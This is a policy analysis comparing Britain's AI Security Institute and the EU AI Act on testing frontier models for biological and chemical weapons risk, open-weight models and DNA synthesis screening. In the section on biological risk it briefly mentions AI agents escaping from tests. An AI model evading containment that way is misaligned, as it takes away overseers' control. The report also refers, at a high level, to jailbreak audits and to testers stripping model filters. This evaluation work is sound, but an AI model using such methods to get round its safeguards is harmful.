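In a speech in Doha on 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said developers should give independent researchers access to advanced models for testing before release. She compared this with safety checks in aviation and medicine. "Released models cannot be recalled," she said, according to *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026). She also contrasted AISI's budget of £80 million a year with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion, or about £1 for every £25,000.

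However, Metreweli thought legal regulation would be too slow and wanted states and companies to agree on a "moral framework" instead, according to Methven (2026), in *Who'll Fight for Us Fleshbags in a World of Super-Powerful AI?*. Her own comparisons with aircraft makers and drug companies count against this. Those companies submit to safety checks because they can't legally sell their products otherwise, not out of moral conviction.

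Reynolds gave the government's case against compulsion the next day. He said AI safety is "not something any one country could pass a law for", because the most advanced models come from the United States and, after a delay, from China (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). A legal step would be counterproductive, he said, if Britain "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that making the risks go away was "not as easy" as passing a law. He also rejected compulsory outside testing before release and defended Britain's sector-based oversight (EconoTimes, 2026, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*).

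Part of this is an argument against slowing AI development, which is how International Business Times UK's *UK Business Secretary Opposes Calls for New AI Law* (2026) presents his remarks. The argument is strong against a unilateral slowdown, because Britain can't make an American company train its models more slowly, and if Britain kept the models out, the company would keep developing them anyway. A testing requirement is a much smaller demand. A company might accept four weeks of tests to keep a profitable market, even if it would never accept a British limit on its research.

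The government is willing to impose legal duties in other fields. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make providers of essential services report serious cyber attacks within 24 hours. It would also bring in tougher fines for breaking the rules and extend them to data centres. But unlike a British hospital or water company, which can't leave the country, an American AI company can escape British rules by not selling there.

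### Would a law cost Britain its access?

AISI needs access to models to test them, ideally before release, while hospitals, businesses and cyber defenders need access to use them. Reynolds was mainly worried about losing the use of the models, whereas supporters of a law mainly want to secure the tests. A law could improve access for testing but reduce access for use.

A simple calculation shows when a law would improve AISI's access. Let *a* be the share of important models that AISI now tests before release, and *w* the share that developers would keep out of Britain to avoid a compulsory test. Suppose that under the law AISI would test every model that came to Britain and none that stayed away. It would then test a share of 1 − *w*, so the law would increase the number of tests only if

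1 − w > a, which is the same as w < 1 − a

If AISI now tests 80% of the models, the law helps as long as developers keep fewer than 20% away. If AISI tests 95%, the limit is only 5%. The more models AISI already tests voluntarily, the fewer tests a law can add and the more it puts at risk. Outsiders can't work out this share, *a*, from what AISI publishes, so MPs are debating a law without one of the most important figures.

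The evidence on *w* is better. In GovAI's study, companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. If a testing law raised Britain's rate to the EU's, *w* would be at most about 4%, and AISI would gain unless it already tested more than 96% of models.

That estimate may be too optimistic about a British law. GovAI's data end before the EU began to enforce its rules. The EU has about 450 million people and Britain about 70 million, so a company gives up much less by skipping Britain. The study also can't show how the US government would react if a British law delayed an American product, which is the reaction Reynolds seems to fear most.

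Critics reply that Britain's access is unreliable even without a law. Methven calls it patchy, and in September, when Britain had no testing law, the White House asked developers to hold new models back from AISI. Forgoing a law therefore doesn't guarantee access, but a law would not necessarily have helped. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a duty to test models sold in Britain would not have applied to it, and a British order could not have overridden an American one.

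Britain has more legal power over companies that operate there. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and a law could cover models that developers build or use in Britain as well as those they sell there. That would include some models that are never sold in Britain, but it would also give companies a reason to move research elsewhere. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that most leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction, which is one reason it wants a convention as well as a law.

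On this evidence, Reynolds has identified a real risk but has not shown that it is large. A narrow power to require access to a model when a company chose to sell it in Britain would probably keep few models out of the country. A power to block releases would be more likely to provoke the companies and Washington.

### Could AISI be both a tester and an enforcer?

AISI now benefits from having no power to punish developers. If it could fine a developer for a hole in its biological filters, the company's lawyers would have good reason to limit what its engineers told the institute. AISI could still demand the model, but not the informal help that makes testing quicker and better, such as early versions or a hint about where the filters are weakest. In October, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described AISI as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grew.

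Metreweli's comparisons with medicines and aviation suggest different answers. Britain's medicines regulator assesses drugs and enforces the law, and companies cooperate because they can't sell a drug without its approval. In aviation, the Civil Aviation Authority enforces safety rules, while the separate Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates crashes without assigning blame, so that pilots and airlines will speak openly. AISI's present work is more like the accident investigators', because AISI looks for unknown weaknesses and learns more if people volunteer information.

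That favours leaving AISI as the tester and giving the legal powers to someone else, such as the new oversight body that the Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed. Deciding what AISI should pass on to the regulator would be difficult. Developers would treat AISI as part of the regulator if it shared everything, but a regulator that saw nothing would need its own virologists and would have to repeat the tests. AISI could handle ordinary weaknesses in private but be required to report any serious biological or chemical weakness that the developer had refused to fix by an agreed date. Developers that fixed these weaknesses would then have little to fear from being open with AISI.

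Separation would also make it easier for the enforcer to challenge developers, because it wouldn't rely on their goodwill for its daily work. In her September letter, Onwurah also questioned whether Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, should go on chairing ARIA, a public research funding agency, while he took up a lobbying role at Anthropic. AISI was not involved, but the case shows how close the government and the companies have become.

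### Can AISI be useful without early access?

Some outside advisers think Britain should prepare for American goodwill to run out, whether or not it passes a law. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute doubts that AISI can support a British strategy for more than another two years. Cavanaugh and Camilleri are more hopeful, because they think AISI has much to offer besides testing models before release.

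Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help build a British industry of private AI testers. Many other testers already use Inspect, AISI's open-source software for running evaluations. AISI could help set standards for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and Britain's national accreditation body could certify the firms that meet them. The government has estimated that the industry, which now adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy, could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI to do more research on how to verify developers' claims and trace what AI agents do. But they warn against overstretching its technical staff, and note that the work with private firms would need a political decision to widen the institute's remit.

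These proposals could make compulsory testing more practical. A law could require a test by any certified firm, as company law requires an audit by a qualified auditor. AISI could then concentrate on setting the standard and examining the most dangerous models. But the developer would usually pay the firm and could choose a lenient one.

For biological and chemical weapons, private testers are a weaker substitute for government testers. Good software doesn't give a firm security-cleared virologists or knowledge of what terrorists have tried, and the government would not want to share that knowledge with dozens of firms. Tests after release would also come too late to prevent misuse in the first weeks.

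### Which arguments concern biological risk?

The present calls for a law are mainly about risks other than biological weapons. The Lords critic spoke about job applicants and benefit claimants, the Joint Committee on Human Rights about discrimination and privacy, and Onwurah about AI agents that escape from tests. Burnham spoke mostly about loss of control and cyber attacks, after an attack disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites MI5's warning about rogue actors' interest in biological weapons, and Metreweli listed chemical and biological weapons among the threats from AI.

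This could affect what a law contains. Parliament might respond to the escaped agents with rules on containment and incident reports, but still not give AISI the right to access a version of Heron without biological filters.

Some of the arguments for compulsion are stronger for biology than for other risks. Sector-based oversight works reasonably well when a bank or a hospital uses AI, because a regulator already supervises them. The Health and Safety Executive inspects laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, but no regulator supervises someone at home who asks a chatbot for help. New criminal penalties would add little, since making a biological weapon is already a serious crime and a person willing to commit mass murder is hard to deter. Liability is also limited, because no company could pay for the damage of a pandemic. These limits make measures before a model's release more important.

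Narayan's call for stronger defences also helps less here, because vaccines and disease surveillance take much longer to build than software fixes.

The best argument against Britain acting alone on biological risk is that diseases cross borders. If Heron's developer avoided a British test by selling only in other countries, an attacker there could still use the model, and the resulting outbreak could reach Britain. Britain would have lost the benefits of Heron, and AISI would have lost the chance to improve the model's filters, while gaining very little protection. A chemical attack usually stays local, so keeping a model out might help slightly more, though a determined person in Britain could probably get round the restriction.

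Laboratory studies also take time, and few companies would hold back a finished model for one as long as the Active Site trial. A law requiring all the evidence before release would therefore encourage developers to rely on question sets. It would make more sense to require developers to give AISI access several weeks before launch, so that it could attack the safeguards, and to let the laboratory studies continue after release. The government would then need the power to demand stronger filters or restrict access to the model if those studies found substantial uplift.

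## Do European advisers find the EU rules too weak or too heavy?

The experts who wrote the Code of Practice's safety chapter consider it a strong first version. Other European specialists in AI risk mostly agree, but some think it leaves too much to the companies. Meta, several industry associations and the US government think it requires too much. These positions overlap in places. The experts who wrote the chapter, for example, want a much larger AI Office, but they also want the strictest duties to apply to fewer companies than the AI Act's threshold may soon cover.

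### Should developers set their own limit for biological risk?

Under the Code, Heron's provider decides how much biological risk is acceptable, writes down the limit in advance and tests the model against it. Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the drafting of these rules, working with six vice-chairs. The chapter's preamble, which the Future of Life Institute has put online, explains that companies are left some room because how best to make the most advanced models safe "remains an evolving challenge". It treats more efficient ways of reaching the same level of safety as progress. The chairs and vice-chairs acknowledged difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, but called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world.

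Siméon Campos, who founded the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, defended the Code more fully in a talk, *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025). He said that rules can prescribe methods or goals, and that the Code mostly prescribes goals. Its detailed measures all serve a general commitment to keep risk acceptable, so a company can't easily follow the letter of one measure while defeating its purpose. Campos also valued the requirement for measurable limits. Before the Code, no company had systematically announced in advance the test scores at which it would stop.

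Writing down a limit early also makes it harder for Heron's provider to choose one that the finished model happens to meet. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that defining "unacceptable" risk forces people to decide how much risk they will accept. With an early limit, the provider would have to decide this before it knew the test results.

But a company can change a limit it set for itself. Campos describes how Anthropic changed its security standard ten days before releasing Claude Opus 4, so that the standard no longer covered theft by insiders. Anthropic said it had changed its mind about the risk, and Campos suspects it had also found insiders harder to guard against than expected. The Code now requires signatories to guard against insiders, but sets no comparable minimum for biological risk.

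Campos's distinction between methods and goals also points to a weakness in the Code, because goal-based rules work best when someone other than the company sets the goal.

His colleague Henry Papadatos would like regulators to eventually set explicit limits on AI risk. In AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), he compares AI with aviation, where the American regulator accepts less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours. He concedes that such limits are still hard to define for AI because methods of managing its risks are so new.

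The aviation figure is useful because regulators can compare it with records from a vast number of flights. No such records exist for biological attacks with AI. Campos's example of a risk estimate is a 1 to 10% chance that someone will misuse a model to kill more than a thousand people. A government would want to know about such an estimate, but if the legal limit were 5%, the estimate could not show whether the model complied.

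A limit based on test results would be more practical. Suppose Heron's provider will accept a model that less than triples novices' success at a laboratory task, while a competitor will accept only one that less than doubles it. Both find that their models multiply success by 2.5. Heron can go on sale, but the competitor has to hold back its model or improve its safeguards, so the more cautious company loses business. The AI Office could reject Heron's limit, but it would need its own view of what the limit should be.

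The argument for leaving the choice to companies was therefore strongest in 2025, when regulators had little experience with biological tests. It will weaken as the AI Office collects Model Reports and sees which tests give consistent results. The chairs recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for instance every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. On that schedule, the first review would fall in summer 2027 and could introduce a common limit for at least one biological test.

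### Should external evaluation be compulsory?

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), removing the requirement for independent external evaluation was discussed during the drafting. The final Code kept the requirement for most cases. The two best statements of the arguments date from spring 2025, when the third draft was under discussion.

In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued for compulsory tests. Lisa Soder works at Interface, a European think tank, and Amin Oueslati at The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. They pointed to Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as companies whose internal checks failed because of conflicts of interest. They considered AI testing especially vulnerable because testers have so much freedom to choose their methods. EU law already requires outside checks on medical devices and machines, and yearly audits of the largest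 online platforms. Soder and Oueslati asked why the most powerful AI models should be exempt "if syringes and boilers are subject to third-party assessment".

They also argued on economic grounds that independent tests would give small European companies information they can't get for themselves. A carmaker is usually powerful enough to demand certificates from its suppliers, but a small company that builds a product on a model from Google or OpenAI has to accept the model as it is. A test would cost the developer little compared with the millions or billions it spends on training.

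Microsoft made the opposite case in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. The paper is unsigned, but the Bundestag's lobby register entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025) shows that Microsoft sent it to the German economy ministry on 8 April 2025. Microsoft argued that recital 114 of the AI Act allows internal or external testing, so a code meant to explain the Act should not make external tests compulsory. It also argued that there were few expert testers and no established way to tell whether their tests were valid, so a compulsory test might use up money and staff without making anyone safer.

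The practical argument is serious for biology, where so much of the testing depends on SecureBio. But a shortage of testers is also a reason to create demand for them. Soder and Oueslati expected new evaluation organisations to enter the market once they could count on customers, and wanted governments to help with grants and an accreditation system.

The two sides were closer than they sounded. Soder and Oueslati accepted an exemption for a company that had searched for four weeks and found no qualified tester. Microsoft wanted the Code to encourage external tests rather than require them, and only when the model posed additional risks compared with existing ones, the company lacked the expertise to assess those risks, and it could find a qualified tester. The final Code excuses a company that can't find a tester or whose model is similarly safe to an existing one, but it doesn't excuse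 a company just for having its own experts. That is sensible, because a company with its own experts can still have a conflict of interest.

The exception for similarly safe models saves work when a company releases a family of models together. Campos gives the example of Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company has shown that Opus, the largest, is safe, and gives the other two similar safeguards, it can concentrate its testing on Opus, so that virologists, who are scarce, don't have to test three nearly identical models.

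A mistake about the largest model could carry over to the others. If a reference model turns out not to be safe, the online *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) gives the company six months to find another reference or complete the assessments it skipped. The company may have to update its Model Report sooner, but six months is a long time to sell a model whose biological risks no outsider has examined.

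If both exceptions were abolished, a company might have to postpone a launch because every qualified tester was busy. It would be better to make the exceptions less necessary. If the AI Office had its own biological testers, or kept a list of accredited ones with time available, few companies could claim that they had found nobody.

### Do the rules burden companies or keep products out of Europe?

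Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also said the Code went far beyond the AI Act. He predicted that this would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe" and hold back European companies that build on them (City AM, *Meta*).

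European businesses had similar worries. TipRanks' *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says* reports that Kaplan cited a letter in which 44 large companies, including Airbus, Bosch and Siemens, asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock". Papadatos counts 46 signatories and writes that they wanted a two-year pause in the duties for general-purpose models. Twelve European digital associations had already complained about the reporting duties in the third draft, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

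The US government also objected. In April 2025 its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments, urging them not to adopt the Code in its current form, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025). The letter called the Code "excessively burdensome", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*.

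Kaplan's concern about uncertainty is reasonable, because the Code leaves much to each provider's judgement and the AI Office may disagree with that judgement. But refusing to sign doesn't remove the uncertainty for Meta, because the Act's own duties are vaguer than the Code's.

Industry also complained that signing an overly strict code puts companies at a disadvantage, as the Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code* argued. The European Commission's *General FAQ* replies that signing is voluntary and that signatories gain trust by being open about how they comply.

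The companies also got some of what they wanted. Microsoft's paper makes it possible to compare one company's requests with the final text.

| What Microsoft asked for in April 2025 | What the final Code says |
|---|---|
| Make external tests optional | Compulsory, with two exceptions |
| Drop the report on a model's risks due four weeks after notification | Only the company's general framework is due by then |
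| Drop the listed qualifications for internal testers | Qualifications are only indicative |
| Drop reports of near misses | Reporting deadlines cover only serious incidents |
| Remove harmful manipulation from the list of specified risks | It stays on the list |

Other companies also lobbied, so Microsoft was not solely responsible for the changes. It did not ask the drafters to take CBRN off the list. Of the changes, the one on near misses matters most for biological weapons. Losing the early report on a model's risks matters less, because Microsoft was right that a company can say little about a model's biological abilities before training is finished.

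Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, said that model providers had "obtained important concessions" and had no excuse not to uphold the Code, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. In a report that Kroet covered in April 2025, civil society groups complained that model providers had privileged access to the drafters, while others could mostly just vote on questions with emojis. Campos counted more than ten workshops with model providers and considered them a strength, because few other people understood the subject. Both views are plausible, since the companies knew most about testing AI models and also had most to gain from weaker rules.

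GovAI's study, whose data end before enforcement began, found no strong evidence that the AI Act had kept products out of Europe. The clearest case of exclusion came from American export controls, which cut Europeans off from Anthropic's best models in June 2026. Bertuzzi (2026) reported the Commission's complaint that such controls "should not be discriminatory" in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*. On 1 July the EU's cybersecurity agency was still waiting for the access to Mythos that Anthropic had offered it, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

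The Code's drafters also worried about excessive burdens, because they expected the compute threshold to catch far more companies than they had written the chapter for. Campos said they had publicly suggested raising it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Heron, trained with about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would then no longer count automatically as a model with systemic risk. The AI Office could spend more time on the strongest models, but it might overlook a smaller one that was unusually good at biology. A higher threshold would be safer if the Commission also ran simple biological tests on models just below it and used its power to designate those with high scores.

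### What did the Digital Omnibus postpone?

The businesses that wanted to pause the AI Act got a delay for some of its duties, but not for those on general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

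The amendment left the duties on CBRN risk in place, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers six days later, as planned. A hospital supplier that builds a diagnostic tool on Heron has more time to meet the rules for that tool, but Heron's provider still has to assess whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

The Omnibus could still affect biological risk indirectly, because the AI Office's small staff would have less time to read biological test reports if it also had to supervise chatbots and search engines. The version Christoph described in May, before the Omnibus was adopted, also made the Office the sole supervisor of AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, and of those that form part of very large online platforms. Christoph warned that this would further strain the Office's resources.

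### Can the AI Office earn the trust that AISI has?

Harry Law, a University of Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, told The Parliament Magazine in May 2026 that AISI had "a proven track record", whereas the AI Office was an "unknown quantity" (Schaefer, 2026, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). He was commenting on Anthropic's refusal to give the EU access to Claude Mythos, and thought the company might want only the best outside testers, with as little bureaucracy and risk of leaks as possible.

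This was Law's interpretation, not Anthropic's, and Schaefer's article contains another possible explanation. The White House opposed wider access to Mythos on security grounds, so Anthropic might have refused access to even a regulator it trusted. The Commission had already held four or five meetings with the company. AISI had trouble with the White House in September despite its good reputation.

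Still, reputation probably matters a great deal when a company has a choice. *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), an American think tank, argues that the EU has legal authority but no testing body that companies and security agencies trust with sensitive models. This criticism applies to biological tests too, because a developer that hands over a model without safeguards needs to know that neither the model nor its answers will leak.

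Three people who helped write the Code drew a different lesson from the Mythos affair and worried about a system in which governments depend on a company's goodwill. Bengio found it deeply concerning that companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle risks like those from Mythos, according to The Decoder. Schaake wanted agreed rules on disclosure and oversight. Daniel Privitera, a vice-chair who founded the Berlin non-profit KIRA, said Europe had no plan for securing access to the most capable models.

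These views are compatible with Law's. A developer has to trust a regulator to keep secrets and understand the tests, but it doesn't have to expect leniency, so the AI Office can earn that trust while keeping its power to impose fines.

The chairs and vice-chairs thought the AI Office should hire as AISI does. They praised the institute for approaching candidates directly, including on trips to California, paying technical staff far more than the usual government salary, and recruiting quickly. They wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the AI Act overall. The unit now has just over 40, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Cybersecurity expertise is useful for models like Mythos but doesn't help much with a virology test.

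The chairs also noticed that the Office's staff were always working to urgent deadlines, so it was nobody's job to follow developments in AI. They proposed a separate foresight unit. In biology, such a unit could watch for new results that make a test obsolete, such as the first finding that models beat virologists at troubleshooting.

Risto Uuk, a European AI policy researcher, told Transformer (*Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*) that leading developers were interested in using the Code as a baseline worldwide. He thought it would be credible internationally only if top experts worked on it.

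### What do people who worked on both approaches recommend?

Two of the Code's vice-chairs helped build the British institute, AISI. Nitarshan Rajkumar co-founded it and Alexander Zacherl joined very early, according to Campos. Both belonged to the group behind the chairs' joint statement, which is the best guide to how they would combine the two approaches. The group presents AISI as a model for recruitment, although it "does not even have regulation to enforce". The group also says the AI Act will give the AI Office unique information about how companies manage risk, and argues that the Office should use it to work closely with other governments while protecting trade secrets and security.

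Another vice-chair, Marta Ziosi, addressed cooperation with Britain in *Looking Ahead*, a policy brief with Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025). The brief describes AISI and the AI Office as having overlapping mandates and distinguishes four levels of engagement between them: collaboration, coordination, communication and separation. For Heron, collaboration might mean a joint biological test, coordination an agreement on who tests what, and communication an exchange of results.

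Exchanging results would be the most sensitive of these. Developers might become more guarded with AISI if it passed its findings to an authority that can fine them, and the AI Office must keep Model Reports confidential.

Sharing methods would be easier. AISI could give the AI Office its private biology and chemistry questions, the experts' scores and its instructions for marking answers, without revealing anything about a particular company. The Office could then put the same questions to every model it evaluates, including those whose developers don't cooperate with Britain.

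## How do the two approaches treat open-weight models, biological design tools and DNA synthesis?

Shared test questions would be easiest to use on open-weight models, because AISI and the AI Office could download the same model and test it without asking the developer. Acting on a bad result is much harder, because the developer can't add a filter to copies that people have already downloaded, as it quickly could to a model that runs only on its own servers.

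Many biological design tools are also free to download, and most of them fall outside the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. That makes checks on the sale of synthetic DNA more important, because a supplier can check an order whichever AI model the customer used.

### What can either authority do about Kimi?

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the weights as still to come, so AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, apparently ran their first tests in the 11 days between those dates. Moonshot released its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and that model's weights on 4 November. A month later, it was the best model anyone could download, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

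The days before the weights are released are valuable for testing, because outsiders can already use the model and the developer can still withhold the weights. AISI can test the model in that time, but Moonshot is free to ignore the results. The European Commission would have less than two weeks to find the evidence it needs for an urgent order.

Neither AISI nor the AI Office has published an assessment of how far K3 or K3.1 Pro could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. AISI's closest public result is that K3 could largely rebuild the protein design tool ProteinMPNN. Beam's developer also included K3 in its small trial.

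*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) covered dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses) and resistance to jailbreaks. It compared K3 on Moonshot's own service, where the company's filter was active, with the published weights run on another company's servers without that filter. This comparison is sensible because an attacker can choose the unfiltered version. However, only the version on Moonshot's service reasoned before answering, so a difference between the two can't be attributed to the filter alone.

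#### Does EU law apply before the weights are public?

EU law can apply to Moonshot even though the company is Chinese. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer can place a model on the EU market by uploading it to a public repository. The AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk have to assess biological risk whether they sell access or give the weights away.

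On paper, the EU approach has a clear advantage over the British one, because its duty applies before a developer publishes a model's weights, which can't be undone. Under the British approach, Moonshot can publish its weights without telling AISI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Chinese open-weight models are easy to adopt and hard to control afterwards.

One weak point of the European duty is that a developer can exclude the EU in its licence. If it does so clearly, the guidelines treat a company that builds the model into a product for the European market as the model's provider. That company would then be responsible for the biological risks of a model it did not train. The rule would not affect someone who ignored the licence and used the model at home, because they would not be selling anything.

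The other is the compute threshold. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. The usual formula, applied to only the active parameters, gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the 10²⁵ threshold.

In tests by CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model built on K2, scored 89.3% on the general knowledge exam MMLU-Pro, compared with 89.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the scores were 40.0% and 73.5%. Neither test measures help with weapons, but the MMLU-Pro scores suggest that a model well below the threshold can have nearly as much textbook knowledge as one of the strongest models of its time. The Commission could still designate such a model on the basis of its capabilities, if it noticed them in time. Moonshot's newer models may have passed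 the threshold.

#### What remains possible after release?

If the Commission ordered Moonshot to withdraw a model whose weights were already public, the company would have to take down its own files, and European cloud companies might stop offering the model. This would make the model harder to find, but anyone who already had a copy could keep using it. The Commission might also struggle to collect a fine from a company with few assets in Europe, though Moonshot could lose European customers for its paid service.

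AISI can't remove the copies either, but an open-weight model is unusually convenient to study. The institute can switch off the model's refusals, keep sensitive questions on its own computers and use the same version for as long as it likes, which suits long laboratory trials with novices. The results can't help Moonshot fix the downloaded copies, but they could help the government decide which vaccines, detection systems or controls on materials it needs first.

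Tests of closed models can give the government some warning of what open-weight models may be able to do. Raschka put the best downloadable model about three months behind the best closed one in early December 2026. The gap may differ in biology, which his calculation did not measure separately. Still, if AISI finds that a closed model gives dangerous help when its filters are off, the government should prepare for a freely available model with similar abilities, perhaps within months.

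Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is one of the few safeguards that remain after release. Moonshot did this with cyberattack material for K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. The same method might reduce a model's knowledge of pathogens, but a user with the right data and enough skill could restore some of it with further training.

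### Why do most biological design tools fall outside the EU's rules?

Evo 2 is a genomic model with public weights that the Arc Institute, an American research organisation, released in 2025. It was trained on the DNA of organisms ranging from bacteria to humans, and it can predict the effects of mutations and generate new DNA sequences.

The AI Act's duties on systemic risk would apply to Evo 2 only if it counted as a general-purpose model and had high-impact capabilities.

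The Commission's rule of thumb treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, images or video. Evo 2 easily exceeds the compute threshold, but it generates DNA. CMS's *Could biological AI slip through the regulatory gap?* (2025), which draws on an article by the biosecurity researcher Melissa Hopkins, warns that the Commission's guidelines could fail to cover biological models, even though the Act emphasises biosecurity.

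A lawyer could still argue that Evo 2 is covered. The guidelines allow exceptions for models that don't fit the rule of thumb but show significant generality and can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Evo 2 works across very different organisms and serves several kinds of research. The Act's annex also mentions biological sequences, which supports this reading. But one could also argue that everything Evo 2 does is a single task, modelling DNA. The guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation, and the Court of Justice would make the final ruling.

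Even if Evo 2 counted as general-purpose, it would probably fall short of the threshold for systemic risk. Its largest version has about 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion DNA letters, each of which counts as a token. The formula for language models gives a reasonable estimate, because Evo 2 also learns by predicting the next item in a sequence:

C ≈ 6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

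This is about 22% of the 10²⁵ threshold and a tenth of the compute for Heron, the invented language model. An error of 30% would not change the conclusion. A successor would need about four and a half times as much compute to reach the threshold.

Most design tools are far smaller. In the ReproBAIT study, agents had 12 hours on one graphics processor to rebuild each tool. Even an Nvidia H100 running at half its peak speed could perform only about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations in that time, nearly 5,000 times fewer than the lower threshold of 10²³. No compute threshold could cover tools of that size without also covering a vast number of harmless models.

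EU law can cover biological design tools indirectly. If an agent can run a protein design tool, or rebuild one from a scientific paper, a provider that follows the Code of Practice should include that ability in its assessment of the underlying general-purpose model. These duties don't apply when an expert uses the design tool directly, because no general-purpose model is involved.

#### Would the Biotech Act close the gap?

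The European Commission's proposed *European Biotech Act* (December 2025) would create an advisory group of up to 25 experts on biotechnology, biosecurity, biodefence and AI. If the group had reasonable grounds to suspect that a biological model outside the AI Act posed "biological systemic risk", it would have to alert the Commission and the member states, which would then have to take "appropriate measures". For a model that the AI Act covers, the group would inform that law's Scientific Panel instead.

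This would make somebody responsible for monitoring the tools. But the articles on alerts don't give the Commission the powers it has over general-purpose models under the AI Act. They don't require the developer to hand over the model, test it or improve its safeguards. The Commission could propose new regulation, but people could download the tool long before it took effect.

Another part of the proposal, which could be stricter, restricts listed "biotechnology products of concern" to people with a legitimate need, and these products can include software. The Commission could change the list without a new law. If it listed a design tool, anyone supplying that tool, even for free, would have to check users' identities and their reasons for wanting it. That would be hard to do with anonymous public downloads. The rule could limit access to dangerous new tools, but it would do little about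 copies already in circulation and would burden academic researchers who share software openly.

AISI can study a tool without first deciding whether it is "general-purpose". Its public work so far concerns how easily agents can copy such tools, how well agents can use biological software, and whether removing training data makes open-weight protein models safer. The last question is relevant to Evo 2 because its developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants.

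The public still has no British or European assessment of how much Evo 2 and similar tools would help an attacker. Such an assessment is difficult because a question set can't show whether a new sequence would work. Someone would have to make the sequence, and testers can't responsibly make a dangerous one. They have to use harmless substitutes and then judge how far the results apply to pathogens.

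### Who checks orders for synthetic DNA?

DNA synthesis uses chemicals or enzymes to build a sequence from scratch, as the Centre for Future Generations' *Emerging biotech atlas part two* explains. It turns a digital design into physical material. Researchers can order DNA from a supplier or make it with a benchtop machine in their own laboratory. Screening usually compares the sequence with those of known dangers and checks who wants it.

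| | Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Rules now | Voluntary guidance from October 2024 | Differing national rules, or none |
| Planned rules | Customer checks and reports of suspicious activity | Customer checks, reports, inspections and fines |
| Stage in early December 2026 | Reportedly under consideration, with no public sign of a bill | Commission proposal, not yet law |

#### Britain's guidance

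The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* addresses customers as well as suppliers. It treats safe and responsible use as necessary for getting the full benefits of engineering biology. In a document on the work of the Regulatory Horizons Council, which advises on regulating new technology, the government said that wider access to synthetic DNA "may present a small increase in biosecurity risk". Voluntary guidance looks proportionate to a small increase, but less so if better AI models make the increase larger.

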